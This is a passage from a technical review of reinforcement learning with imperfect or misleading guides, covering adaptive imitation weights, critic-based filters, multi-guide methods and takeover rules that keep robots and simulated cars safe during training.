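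Centa and Preux (2022), in *Soft Action Priors*, give each state a weight ω(s) between 0 and 1. Their guide supplies a probability π_g(a|s) for every action. The weight scales both an imitation term in the policy update and a reward bonus of ω(s′)·log π_g(a′|s′), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Training adjusts ω to reduce

[V(s) − r − γ·V(s′) − ω(s′)·log π_g(a′|s′)]²,

where V is the critic's estimate of the return from a state. The idea is to give the guide more weight where its probabilities help to account for the critic's errors. This is a rather indirect test of whether the advice is good.

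They tested it on 1,000 random grid mazes, with a trained agent as the guide. To imitate realistic faults, they replaced the guide's advice with deliberately bad advice in a few states that the learner was likely to visit. The learner typically visited about 130 different states during training. The table gives the return over all of training relative to an unguided agent, which scores 0.

| Guide | Same weight everywhere | Learned weight for each state |
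|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.029 | 0.025 |
| Bad advice in 3 states | −0.038 | −0.016 |
| Bad advice in 5 states | −0.101 | −0.041 |
| Bad advice in 10 states | −0.248 | −0.133 |

The learned weights roughly halved the damage from bad advice and did almost no harm when the guide was sound. With three bad states, the method did slightly worse than the unguided agent in these figures, although Centa and Preux write that it still did better. Some damage remained because the learner kept taking a good deal of bad advice. Its weights averaged about 0.30 in the bad states and 0.43 to 0.46 in the others, and a state has to come up many times before its weight moves far from the starting value of 0.5.

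ADVISOR, a method from 2021, sets the weight according to whether the learner can copy the guide. It trains an extra policy purely on imitation and reduces the guidance wherever that policy fails to match the guide. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this reacts too late in a maze where the guide has access to the correct branch, but the learner must press a button off the main path to find out which one leads to the goal. The learner can copy the guide perfectly until the path splits, so ADVISOR keeps the guidance strong up to that point, even though the learner needs to leave the path earlier to reach the button. The weight can also fall too far. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) adapted ADVISOR to a guide that trains alongside the learner. The extra policy could not keep up with the guide, so the weight soon fell to almost nothing, leaving only ordinary PPO.

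On real robot arms, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, use the consistency of a human guide. The person takes over when the robot struggles, and a network learns the average action and the spread σ(s) of the person's actions in each state. The learner has to keep its squared distance from the average action below 6·σ(s) + 0.1, where 6 is the number of movement controls. Another network holds a weight β(s), which rises where the learner exceeds this limit and falls where it does not. The actor then minimises

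[−Q(s, π(s)) + β(s)·distance²]/(1 + β(s)).

With β(s) = 9, imitation makes up 90% of the total weight, and with β(s) = 0 only the critic counts. People all pick up a decorative knot in much the same way, so the learner stays close to them. Their movements vary when they try to hang it on a small hook, so the learner has more freedom there.

In an ablation on closing a bin, a constant imitation weight of 0.5 gave as fast a start as the full method, and the robot could do the task unaided after ten minutes. It then got worse as more imperfect takeovers entered the data. With no imitation term, the robot did about as well as with the full method but took 13 minutes longer.

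The method of Zhao and colleagues relies on bad advice being inconsistent. That is plausible for a person with shaky hands, but a person who always approaches the hook from the wrong side gives bad advice consistently. So does a badly tuned PID controller, which returns the same action every time. For engineered guides, the most common kind in practice, the spread of the actions contains no information about the guide's quality.

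### When the guide and the critic pull in different directions

Some recent work looks at the two parts of the actor's update instead. The critic's gradient and the imitation term's gradient each push the policy's parameters in some direction, and the angle between them is easy to compute. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Behavior Prior Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the imitation term by

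g = max(0, 1 − m − cos θ),

where θ is this angle and m is a small margin. With m = 0, the factor is 0 when the gradients agree, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. Conflict therefore strengthens the guidance. On two simulated locomotion tasks, removing the factor made results clearly worse than at any of the three base weights they tried with it.

How the guidance weight should respond to conflict depends on which side is wrong, and the angle does not show that. On a tumour-treatment task in *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (2026), the critic was wrong. A rule-based guide cured all ten test cases, yet in 96% of the states along its successful course of treatment, the critic rated the failed learner's action above the guide's. Stronger guidance would probably have helped there. In *RAIL* (2026), the guides had information that the learner lacked.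 COSIL, which adapts its weight to hold the learner at a chosen distance from the guide, did poorly because the imitation term favoured actions that were bad for a learner without that information. In such a case, raising the weight in response to conflict would make things worse.

Gao and colleagues' positive result is weak evidence about outside guides, because they didn't use one. Their "expert" is a network trained on the agent's own experience. It proposes ten actions, and the critic picks the one it rates highest. An independent controller can be wrong in ways that such a guide can't, because the critic doesn't filter its actions first.

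### What the designer still has to set

Each of these methods replaces a guidance weight with other numbers. The table lists the main numbers and the values the researchers used or tried.

| Method | What adjusts the guidance | What the designer sets |
|---|---|---|
| TGRL | Gap between the guided and reward-only policies | Maximum weight (3), starting λ (9), step size (0.003) |
| Learned guide share | Gap between guide and learner blocks | Block length (100 or 30), price (0.3), imitation weight (0.1 or 1), starting share (0.5), maximum share (0.7), step size (0.03) |
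| Adaptive action priors (Centa and Preux) | The critic's errors | Strength of the weight's updates (1, 0.3, 0.03 or 0.003) |
| Weight from human consistency (Zhao and colleagues) | Distance from the person's usual action | Extra tolerance (0.1), step size (a hundredth of the other networks') |
| Gradient conflict (Gao and colleagues) | Angle between two gradients | Base weight (1), fading factor (0.97), margin |

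The number of settings matters less than whether their values carry over to a new task. TGRL does best on this, since one set of values served all of its tasks. The penalty in the learned guide share also stayed the same for all 34 tasks in that study. However, Affinita and colleagues set the imitation weight ten times higher for the mazes than for the control tasks, and they shortened the blocks from 100 steps to 30 in the mazes. An engineer with a new machine no longer needs a handover schedule but still has to choose an imitation weight, and a wrong choice can leave the learner no better than its guide.

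In the tests by Centa and Preux, the strength of the updates to ω replaced the guidance weight as the setting to choose. On five simulated locomotion tasks, the largest value worked best where a constant weight had failed, and smaller values generally worked well where a constant weight had done well, so a designer would need to know how good the guide was to choose a value. Gao and colleagues still fade their guidance on a schedule set by hand, multiplying the base weight by 0.97 every 20,000 steps, which leaves 5% of it after two million steps. Performance dropped noticeably with a factor of 0.99, which leaves 37%.

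Rules for switching the guide off also depend on the scale of the rewards. Moroncelli and colleagues set their threshold for dropping the guide at an average reward of 3, because stuck runs often hovered around 2. That threshold would have to change if someone rescaled the rewards. The penalty in the learned guide share avoids this by using the spread of the block scores as its unit, and a similar unit would probably work for the threshold.

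## Can the learner recover from a poor or misleading guide?

A guide can be bad in at least four ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another. A mediocre guide is somewhat wrong everywhere. It gets a robot across a room, but slowly and by a long route. A patchy guide steers the robot well in most places but badly in a few, such as near a stairwell. A privileged guide acts well on information the learner lacks, such as which of two doors is unlocked, so a learner that copies it faithfully has to guess. A misleading guide keeps the robot from the goal, either through a systematic fault or because somebody designed it to.

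Some methods prevent full recovery by design. Under strict action guidance, the agent never improves on the guide wherever the guide acts. An agent that can only adjust the guide's action by up to Φ can't reach any action farther away than that. The other methods let the learner stop following the guide, provided that the training method can detect when it should.

### Weak guides

Affinita and colleagues mostly tested mediocre guides, such as PPO agents whose training they had stopped early. On six of their 25 control tasks, the guide's return was less than half the best return that any method reached. The table shows the guide's return on those six tasks and each learner's median final return over five runs.

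| Task | Guide | Learned guide share | PPO without a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole, sparse reward | 256 | 987 | 944 |
| Swing up a pole on a cart, sparse reward | 329 | 783 | 566 |
| Swing up a two-link arm, sparse reward | 16 | 54 | 19 |
| One-legged robot, standing | 386 | 778 | 436 |
| One-legged robot, hopping | 100 | 378 | 134 |
| Humanoid, standing up | 273 | 993 | 936 |

The guided learner at least doubled the guide's return on all six tasks, and it also beat the unguided learner on all six.

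The cart-pole swing-up task allows a cleaner comparison because only the guide's quality changed. The guide is a controller that plans with a model of the machine. Affinita and colleagues reduced the masses in that model by up to 90% and left the simulated machine unchanged. The worse the model, the sooner the guide's share of control reached zero. The learner reached a normalised return of about 0.7 at every setting except the worst, where its return was lower but still above plain PPO's.

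Other approaches sometimes handled a weak guide better than this method. In the lava maze with the very weak guide, the learned share had a final score of 0.42. All three linear schedules scored higher, as did PPO starting from a clone of the guide (0.58), while plain PPO scored 0.06. It is unclear why the schedules did better, since they used the same blocks and imitation weight.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested a mediocre guide on the simulated pen-turning hand, in a version of the task where both guide and learner could see the pen. With TGRL, which adjusts the guidance by comparison with a reward-only policy, the learner quickly reached the guide's level. It then kept improving until it performed about as well as an agent trained on reward alone, so in this test the guide neither harmed nor improved the final result.

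### Guides that know more than the learner

Copying a privileged guide can fail even if every action the guide takes is optimal. Shenfeld and colleagues illustrate this with Tiger Door, the maze where one arm of a forked corridor leads to the goal and the other leads to a trap. The goal and the trap swap places at random between episodes, and the learner has to press a button off the main route to find out which arm leads to the goal. The guide always knows where the goal is, so it goes straight there without pressing the button.

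Situations that look the same to the learner can look different to the guide, and the guide then gives different advice in them. A copy learns the average:

π(a|o) = E[π_g(a|s) | o],

where o is what the learner observes and the average runs over all states s that look like o. At the fork, the guide goes left in half the episodes and right in the other half. The copy therefore turns each way with probability 1/2 and reaches the goal in 50% of its attempts. More data does not help. Nor does querying the guide in the states the learner visits, as DAgger does, because the guide has no reason to go to the button from anywhere.

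With continuous actions, averaging the guide's actions can be worse than guessing between them. If the guide sometimes steers hard left and sometimes hard right, and the imitation term penalises squared distance, the learner minimises that term by steering straight ahead, into the wall between the two arms.

Reward gives the learner a reason to take the detour. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and the trap −1, the direct route takes 10 steps, and visiting the button adds 4. A learner that copies the guide earns 0 on average. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Shenfeld and colleagues used, a learner that visits the button first earns 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23, but it has to depart from the guide's actions well before the fork.

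TGRL found the detour. Shenfeld and colleagues also varied how often the guide succeeded, so some guides were both privileged and unreliable. They did the same in Lava Crossing, a maze where the guide sees the whole map and the learner sees only the 5 × 5 cells in front of it. The table gives the learner's average success rate over ten runs.

| Guide's success rate | Learner in Tiger Door | Learner in Lava Crossing |
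|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 100% | 97% |
| 40% | 100% | 65% |

In Tiger Door, the guide's quality made no difference to the final result. In Lava Crossing, the learner outperformed both imperfect guides, but with the worse one it still failed a third of the time. An unguided agent never succeeded in that maze, so the learner probably depended on the guide for the successes it learned from.

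The pen-turning task is a more practical case of privilege when the learner has only touch sensors. The learner has to run its fingers along the pen to find its position, which the guide never does because it receives the position directly. A learner trained only to copy the guide had a success rate 24 percentage points below the guide's, and TGRL reduced that gap to 5 points.

Other remedies did less well in these experiments. ADVISOR, which reduces guidance where the learner fails to match the guide, did no better than copying in Tiger Door or in a maze that tests memory. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried potential-based shaping, with the value function of a cloned policy as the score. It needed no tuning, but it learned more slowly than the other guided methods and did not work well on every task.

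An information gap is sometimes harmless. On three simulated locomotion tasks, the guide received the joints' positions and velocities, while the learner received only the positions. A learner with a memory can work out velocities from successive positions, and plain copying reached the guide's performance slightly sooner than TGRL did. Shenfeld and colleagues note that it is hard to know in advance whether the gap will cause trouble in a new task.

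### A guide that never succeeds

Affinita and colleagues designed a task in which the guide is patchy and its errors are always fatal. A point mass has to cross a frozen lake on a grid of 36 × 36 cells, a third of which are holes that end the episode. Five walls with alternating doorways force a winding route of 123 cells. The only reward is for reaching the goal. The ice turns the commanded acceleration by 90 degrees 30% of the time. The guide plans the shortest path and tracks it with a simple controller, ignoring the slips. Its path passes close to the corners of holes, and the guide never reaches the goal.

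A learner trained with the learned guide share reached the goal in 98.5% of episodes, compared with 28% for jump-starting and 4% for kickstarting. PPO never succeeded, whether it started from scratch or from a clone of the guide. The most successful learner kept the guide's general route but stayed farther from the holes.

Jump-starting probably struggled because a long roll-in with this guide tends to end in a hole before the learner gets control. The learned share lets the learner take over at many points along the route, including just before the dangerous corners. The result comes from a single map, used for both training and testing, and Affinita and colleagues had to adapt jump-starting to an on-policy algorithm it was not designed for. Still, those details alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 70 percentage points.

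### Filtering advice with the critic

An obvious defence against a patchy guide is to decide in each state whether its advice is worth copying. The Q-filter, which Nair and colleagues introduced for recorded demonstrations, applies the imitation term only where

Q(s, a_g(s)) > Q(s, π(s)).

If the critic is accurate, the learner copies the guide in the open room and ignores it near the stairwell. The guidance also fades without a preset schedule, because the critic rates the guide's actions above the learner's less often as the learner improves.

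Bøhn, Moe and Johansen (2019), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Suboptimal Guidance*, found that the filter is unreliable early in training, partly because controllers act many times a second. A single action therefore changes the outcome very little, and the guide's and learner's actions have nearly equal values. If the guide's action is worth 0.80 and the learner's 0.79, and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the filter favours the better action only about 56% of the time.

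The second reason is that the actor searches for actions the critic rates highly, including those it overrates. If the actor has in effect picked the highest-rated of ten actions, each worth 0.79, the critic rates the guide's better action higher in only about one comparison in eight. The filter therefore rejects most of the guide's advice when it would help the learner most. In the experiments, the original filter accepted few of the guide's actions at first and later settled at accepting 30% to 50% of them, regardless of the task and the guide's quality.

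Bøhn and colleagues replaced the left-hand side with a critic trained beforehand on the guide's own experience and then frozen:

Q_g(s, a_g(s)) > Q(s, π(s)).

Q_g estimates the return if the guide keeps acting, and it is reasonably accurate from the first step of the learner's training. The learner's critic starts as a copy of Q_g, so the two are on the same scale. Training Q_g requires experience with the guide, but logs from a controller already in use may be enough.

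Bøhn and colleagues tested hand-written controllers as guides on three simulated robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. The guide for picking up and placing a block solved every test case, while the guide for sliding a puck to a target solved 21%. With the new filter, the learner copied most of the perfect guide's actions and fewer of the weaker guides', and it copied less as it improved. When they removed the imitation term and kept only the copied critic, the learner did about as well as one without a guide.

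The improved filter was much more successful than the original at picking and placing, where the guide was perfect. For sliding, where the guide was poor, the two filters reached the same final performance. Both did far better than a guidance weight that fell linearly to zero over 500,000 steps, which succeeded at all in only one of five runs. This supports filtering over a fixed schedule when the guide is poor, but Bøhn and colleagues deliberately did not tune the schedule.

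The frozen critic also introduces a new error, because the two returns being compared now depend on different later actions, the guide's and the learner's. Suppose the guide takes a wrong turn and then drives flawlessly, for a return of 0.7. The learner turns the right way but later hits the table, for an average return of 0.4. The filter makes the learner copy the wrong turn, even though the guide's higher return comes from its later actions.

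With a privileged guide, this error can become permanent. In the Tiger Door example, the guide goes straight to the goal and earns 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 from the start, while the best possible learner earns 0.23. The guide would always score higher in the comparison at the start, so the imitation term would keep discouraging the detour that the learner needs. Bøhn and colleagues did not test a privileged guide.

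### Choosing among several guides and the learner

A designer with several patchy guides could let each one advise where it is strongest. Let V_k(s) be the return that guide k would earn by acting from state s to the end of the episode, and let

f(s) = max_k V_k(s)

be the best of these values. MAMBA, a method from 2020, uses f as its baseline. It rates an action by

A(s, a) = r + E[f(s′)] − f(s),

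so an action scores well if it leads to a state from which some guide would do well.

Always following the highest-valued guide, and choosing again at every step, is at least as good as following any single guide throughout. To see this, suppose guide k has the highest value in state s. Then f(s) = V_k(s), and f(s′) ≥ V_k(s′) in every next state. When guide k chooses the action, the average rating is therefore at least

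E[r + V_k(s′)] − V_k(s) = 0,

because V_k(s) is by definition the expected reward for guide k's next action plus its value afterwards. Adding up the ratings over an episode cancels the intermediate f terms, as in the proof for reward shaping. The return of the switching policy minus f(s_0) is then a sum of terms that are each zero or more on average.

This ensures only that the agent does as well as the best guide. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) points out that MAMBA keeps imitating the guides even when all of them are poor. Its method, robust policy improvement, adds the learner to the guides over which f takes its maximum.

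Suppose the learner's value in the current state is 0.8 and the best guide's is 0.5. An action earns no reward and leads to a state where these values are 0.9 and 0.4. If f covers only the guides, the action's rating is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so training discourages it. If f includes the learner, the rating is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, and the method becomes ordinary actor-critic learning once the learner is better than every guide in every state. MAMBA reduces the problem with guide-only ratings by mixing them with longer-run rewards, but its mixing weight is fixed in advance.

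The method estimates all these values, and a wrong estimate can make a bad guide look good. Liu and colleagues train five networks for each policy and use the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty. If the spread for the highest-valued policy exceeds a threshold Γ, the method uses the learner's own value instead. The table gives the final returns for several thresholds. With a threshold of 0, the learner never relies on a guide's estimated value.

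| Task | Γ = 0 | Γ = 0.5 | Γ = 1 | Γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 253 | 291 | 251 | 53 |
| Walking | 329 | 402 | 253 | 32 |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 446 | 670 | 395 | 302 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 34 | 38 | 46 | 54 |

On three of the four tasks, trusting uncertain estimates was much worse than ignoring the guides' values. The method's protection against bad advice therefore depends heavily on the threshold Γ. Liu and colleagues set Γ to 0.5 and found it worked well nearly everywhere. But the spread is measured in units of return, so a designer would probably have to change Γ if the rewards were ten times larger.

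In their main comparison, Liu and colleagues tested robust policy improvement on eight tasks, each with three mediocre guides that had different strengths. The guides were agents saved at different points in training. Robust policy improvement beat MAMBA, PPO and three other methods on all eight tasks, but it lost at pressing a button when they repeated the robot-arm tasks with denser rewards. With a guide they describe as bad and a reward only for success, it beat MAMBA at opening a tap. With no guide, it did about as well as PPO on the pendulum task.

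On the running task, a mediocre guide helped the learner more than a near-optimal one. The near-optimal guide rarely visits bad states, so the networks had no data for estimating that guide's value in the states an untrained learner mostly visits.

Ranking guides by their returns can also exclude helpful ones. The guide on the frozen lake never reaches the goal, so its true value is zero in every state. That value would give neither the filter with a frozen critic nor robust policy improvement any basis for copying the guide, yet its advice made a 98.5% success rate possible. Requiring evidence that a guide earns rewards gives the learner more protection against bad advice, but it also rules out guides that only lead the learner to useful states.

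### Copying good advice more strongly

A softer approach is to copy all the advice but weight it by its results. Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, used this with vision-language models, which choose actions from an image and a written prompt. Their learner queries the model when its own action probabilities are close to even, executes the suggested action, and then imitates it with weight

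w = exp(A/τ), up to a maximum of 20.

Here A is the critic's estimate of the action's advantage, and τ sets how sharply the weight changes with A. With τ = 1, advice gets a weight of 1.65 if its advantage is 0.5 and 0.61 if its advantage is −0.5. The weight is always positive, so the learner still copies bad advice, but less strongly. Early in training, before the critic has seen any successes, good and bad advice get similar weights.

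Weighting the copying made no consistent difference in the experiments. Across six small tasks with three runs each, plain copying scored higher on two, weighted copying scored slightly higher on three, and one was a tie. The differences were all within the variation between runs. Without any copying, returns collapsed on nearly every task, even when the guide was a perfect rule-based program.

In the same experiments, a guide's own performance poorly predicted its usefulness. In a task about building a sum from playing cards, the models Gemma and Qwen scored −3.4 and 0.2 alone, but a learner guided by Gemma reached the maximum of 10, while one guided by Qwen stayed at 0. In a card-matching task, Qwen never earned a reward by itself, but the learner it guided solved the task completely.

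Bonetta and colleagues also replaced the model's advice with random advice, which never improved on plain PPO. In a small maze with a gap in a wall of lava, PPO scored 0.945 alone, 0.69 with Qwen as the guide, and 0 with random advice. These are the best scores in each run, so the guided learner never recovered within its 100,000 steps. They conclude that the method is unsuitable for uninformative or systematically misleading guides. Recovery is difficult partly because copying a mistake makes the learner more confident, so it asks for help less often and may keep making the mistake.

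### Guides that mislead

Uchendu and colleagues give an example in which jump-starting with a guide trained simply to stand still makes learning slower than random exploration. If the goal is 15 steps away and the guide stands still for the first 90 of 100 steps, the learner has 10 steps left and can't reach the goal, whereas random exploration gets all 100 steps.

How long this lasts depends on the handover rule. If the designer shortens the roll-in only when the return passes a fixed threshold, the return stays at zero and the guide stays in control. If the rule compares the return with the best so far, a return of zero ties the previous best, so the roll-in keeps shrinking and the robot loses only the time spent on the early stages. Uchendu and colleagues raise this as a limitation but did not test it.

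Love, Ajoodha and Rosman, in *Should I Trust You?*, did test a guide that always gives wrong advice, although only in decisions that last a single step. Their learner keeps a running estimate of each guide's reliability. After n pieces of advice, of which the learner judges x to be right, the estimate is

(x + 1)/(n + 2).

The learner's estimate of the probability that a guide's advice is right starts at 1/2. With one guide, the learner follows the advice with a probability equal to this estimate, and ignores it once the estimate falls below 0.25. The estimate drops to 1/5 after three pieces of advice have been judged wrong and none right.

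Love and colleagues tested this on 100 randomly generated problems, each with 1,024 states and eight actions, for 80,000 decisions. When the guide was always wrong, the learner's estimate of the guide's reliability fell to 0.02, and the learner earned almost exactly what an unaided one did. An agent that followed all the advice never found the best policy. When the guide was always right, the learner's caution made it improve more slowly than the agent that followed all the advice, though still faster than the unaided learner.

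The learner improved faster with seven guides whose reliability ranged from 0 to 1 than with one perfect guide. The method can use a guide known to be wrong, because each of that guide's suggestions is evidence against one action.

Judging the advice is easier here than it would be for the robot because each decision is a single step. The reward arrives immediately and depends on one action, so the learner soon judges the advice accurately. In a long task, the learner would have to judge advice with its critic and would face the same problems as the Q-filter.

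The method also assumes that a guide is equally reliable in every state, and Love and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious guide could exploit this. Suppose the guide is right in 95 of 100 states, but the choice in those states changes the reward by only 0.01. In the other five, the guide is wrong and the choice changes the reward by 1. If each state comes up equally often, the estimate of the guide's reliability approaches 0.95, and the learner follows the bad advice most of the time in the five states where the choice matters most.

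In the closest test on tasks with many steps, Centa and Preux planted bad advice, and their learned weights only partly undid the damage. None of the experiments that introduced TGRL, the learned guide share, the improved Q-filter and robust policy improvement used a guide built to mislead. Liu and colleagues argue that MAMBA would keep imitating its guides even if all of them were adversarial, but they did not test this.

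Judging by their design, TGRL and the learned share should cope with a misleading guide if rewards are frequent, because the guide would soon fall behind in the comparison. They might not if rewards are sparse. When neither guide nor learner ever reaches the goal, their blocks all earn nothing, so the comparison does not lower the learned share and the learner keeps imitating the guide. This is why the method could benefit from a guide that never crossed the lake, but it would also keep imitating a guide that drives in circles. TGRL has a similar weakness, because if its guided policy and its reward-only policy both earn nothing, the gap between them is zero and the comparison does not lower the guidance weight.

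## Can a guide keep the learner safe during training?

A guide that is useless for reaching a goal can still be good at avoiding crashes. Daoudi and colleagues tested scripted emergency guides like this on three simulated tasks. In one, a cart has to swing a pole upright without moving more than 1.9 units from the centre of its track, and the guide pushes the cart back towards the centre with full force once it is more than 0.2 units away. In another, a point mass has to move in a circle between two barriers, each 6 units from the centre, and the guide pushes it inwards once it is 2 units from the centre. In the third, a ball has to reach a target among five obstacles, and the guide pushes it away from any obstacle within 3 units.

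Each violation reduced the reward by 1,000 points, but the aim was to have no violations, even in the first episode. This rules out methods that learn to avoid violations only by experiencing them.

### Why a penalty does not stop a crash

The imitation penalty with a constant guidance weight β mostly failed to keep the learner safe, as most weights led to violations early in training. On the cart task, only β = 0.5 kept the cart on its track, while weights of 1, 2 and 5 did not. If the penalty worked like a safety limit, the heavier weights should have been safer. Daoudi and colleagues attribute the one success to luck.

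Strict action guidance, where the guide takes control in its region, prevented violations throughout training. Adding a learned correction to the guide's action also prevented them if the bound Φ was small enough. The table gives the average return over training as a fraction of the best return observed. Returns include the penalties for violations.

| Task | No guide | Imitation penalty | Strict guidance | Bounded correction |
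|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Circle between barriers | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Target among obstacles | −0.29 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

The penalty has no effect before the first update, however large β is. Later updates train the network on stored states, so its behaviour in a new state near the barrier depends on how well it generalises. A rule that constrains the executed action works immediately. If an untrained network outputs full force to the right when the cart is 1 unit right of centre, strict guidance applies full force to the left instead.

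Even this works only if the guide acts early enough. Suppose full force slows the cart by 2 units per second, every second. A guide that takes over 0.2 units from the centre has 1.7 units left to stop the cart, so it can handle speeds up to √(2·2·1.7) ≈ 2.6. If it takes over at 1.0, the highest safe speed is only 1.9. This is probably why Daoudi and colleagues saw violations, even with strict guidance, when they moved the trigger farther from the centre. However, the early trigger leaves the guide in control of almost 90% of the track.

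A learned correction also reduces this margin. If forces run from −1 to 1 and Φ is 0.5, the correction can halve the braking force, and the highest safe speed at 0.2 drops from 2.6 to 1.8. A safe Φ therefore depends on the machine's speed and the trigger's position. Daoudi and colleagues could set the trigger by hand because they knew where the danger was, and they acknowledge that this may be a strong assumption in more complex systems.

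### Overriding actions the guide would rarely choose

In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) address driving in traffic, where the hazards move. Their method, EGPO, uses the guide's own policy to determine when the guide takes over. It requires a guide that gives a probability density π_g(a|s) for every action. The car executes the learner's proposed action if its density is at least η. Otherwise, the guide takes over and draws an action from its own distribution. The researchers also tried fixed rules that triggered a takeover near other vehicles or the edge of the road. The learner trained with those rules later reached its destination in 57% of test runs, compared with 85% for the one trained with the density threshold.

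Peng and colleagues derive a bound on the risk during training. Let ε be the highest probability, over all states, that the guide's next action leads to an unsafe state. Let K be the size of the set of actions that pass the threshold, measured in the state where that set is largest. For a single control, such as steering, this size is a length. With discount factor γ, the expected discounted number of failures is at most

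ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)).

With ε = 0.001, γ = 0.99, η = 0.5 and K = 1, the first factor, which is the bound for the guide driving alone, is 0.1. The bracket is 1 + 2 + 99 = 102, so the bound for guide and learner together is 10.2. A failure at every step would give 100, so the bound rules out constant crashing. But if the guide's error rate ε is 0.01, the bound rises to 102, which is above 100 and therefore rules nothing out.

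The proof starts by showing that few unsafe actions can pass the threshold. Every action that passes has a density of at least η, and the guide's unsafe actions have a total probability of at most ε, so the unsafe actions that pass form a set of size at most ε/η, or 0.002 in the example. Each step the learner takes contributes ε/η for immediate danger and γεK/(1 − γ) for danger in later states. Summing these over the discounted steps and adding the guide's own risk gives the bound.

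The allowance for later danger supplies 99 of the 102, and the proof doesn't need it. The assumption about ε already covers every state, including those the learner steers into, so the risk of each step can be added up directly. That risk is at most ε/η from the learner's actions plus ε from the guide's. The total is

ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η),

which is 0.3 in the example, under the same assumptions.

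The proof's assumptions are a bigger problem than its arithmetic. It treats the learner's π(a|s) as at most 1, which is true of probabilities but not of densities. For example, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a peak density of about 4. With continuous steering, a learner could concentrate almost all its choices on the unsafe actions that pass, even if they fill a strip only 0.002 wide, so neither 10.2 nor 0.3 is guaranteed.

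The guide must also have a small error rate in every state, including one where the car is a metre from a wall at high speed. No action is safe there, so the assumption fails for the same reason that a late trigger fails on the cart. The bound also covers only the guide and learner together, not the learner driving alone.

The method worked well with a good guide. Peng and colleagues trained a learner with it in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on 100 scenes with traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles. The guide was an agent that reached its destination in 86% of test runs. Collisions per training episode stayed close to zero and below the guide's rate over 200,000 steps, or about 11 hours of driving. Guides with success rates of 60% and 30% led to more collisions in training and lower returns.

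The bound gives a stronger guarantee when η is high, which leaves the learner fewer actions. But in the experiments, performance fell as η rose above 0.05, because the learner had less freedom to explore. At η = 0.05 the simpler bound is 2.1 instead of 0.3, so the best setting for learning has a much weaker guarantee.

In a small trial on one map, a person replaced the trained guide and took over whenever it seemed necessary. The learner reached a 90% success rate after 15,000 steps, with a total training cost of about 6, where each collision adds 1. SAC-Lagrangian, an unguided method that penalises collisions, took 185,000 steps to reach 94% and had a total cost of 452. The cost per thousand steps was 0.4 with the human guide and 2.4 for SAC-Lagrangian. The supervised car crashed about a sixth as often, and the rest of the difference in total cost came from its much shorter training. EGPO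 also has to discourage the learner from provoking takeovers, a problem that becomes serious once the guide is gone.

### Letting through actions that cost little

A density threshold also blocks good actions that the guide would not choose. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car stuck behind a slow vehicle. The guide's policy favors following, so overtaking has a low density under it. The guide therefore takes over every time the learner tries to overtake, and the car never gets past.

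Their method, TS2C, compares estimated returns instead. The guide takes over if

V_g(s) − E[Q_g(s, a)] > δ,

where the average is over the learner's actions. V_g(s) is the return from letting the guide drive from state s, and Q_g(s, a) is the return from taking action a first and then letting the guide drive. The learner may therefore do something unusual as long as it is expected to cost no more than δ.

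This rule limits how far the combined policy can fall below the guide. Adding up Q_g(s, a) − V_g(s) along an episode, with discounting, gives the difference in return between the combined policy and the guide. On the guide's steps the terms average zero, and on the learner's steps they average at least −δ. If p is the guide share, counted with the same discounting, then

J(combined) ≥ J(π_g) − (1 − p)·δ/(1 − γ).

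With p = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the combined policy loses at most 8 points of return. Xue and colleagues use a version of p that gives more weight to takeovers where the two policies disagree strongly. There is no limit on how much the combined policy can outperform the guide.

For safety, they subtract κ times the number of crashes from the reward and apply the same rule. Writing C for the expected discounted number of crashes and rearranging the bound gives

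C(combined) ≤ C(π_g) + (1 − p)·δ/(κ(1 − γ)) + [J(combined) − J(π_g)]/κ.

The last term allows the car to crash more often if it earns more reward. If κ is 10 and the combined policy earns 50 points more than the guide, the bound permits five extra crashes. A designer who wants few crashes has to choose a large κ, which brings back the problem of setting a weight.

Xue and colleagues argue that TS2C's safety bound is tighter than EGPO's because it grows with 1/(1 − γ) rather than 1/(1 − γ)². But the square comes from the allowance for later danger, which the EGPO proof doesn't need, and the TS2C bound has the extra term for reward. The bounds therefore do little to show which rule is safer.

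The rule also needs estimates of Q_g. To get them, Xue and colleagues first let the guide drive, with some random noise so that it visits more states, and train several networks on the resulting data. The guide takes over if the average of the networks' estimates gives a loss above δ, or if their estimates for the learner's actions differ too much. The second condition covers situations that are too rare in the training data for the estimates to be reliable.

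Q_g may undervalue manoeuvres that take several steps. It is calculated as if the guide drives after the learner's first action, so it includes little benefit from moving into the overtaking lane if the guide would then return behind the slow vehicle. The rule probably allows overtaking to start because one small turn of the wheel lowers Q_g by less than δ, not because Q_g includes the benefit of getting past.

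In MetaDrive, TS2C learned within 200,000 steps with guides of high, medium and low quality, and it outperformed the imperfect ones. EGPO did much worse than TS2C with the medium and low-quality guides, and had more crashes during training. With the medium guide, TS2C also had fewer crashes than SAC and PPO did without a guide. The guide's takeovers soon became rare under TS2C but stayed frequent under EGPO. TS2C also beat unguided SAC on three simulated control tasks outside driving, although EGPO did best on one of them, balancing a pendulum. These comparisons used four runs per method. They make a good case for judging actions by value when the guide is mediocre, provided the guide's values can be learned before the learner starts to drive.

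### Asking for help when uncertain

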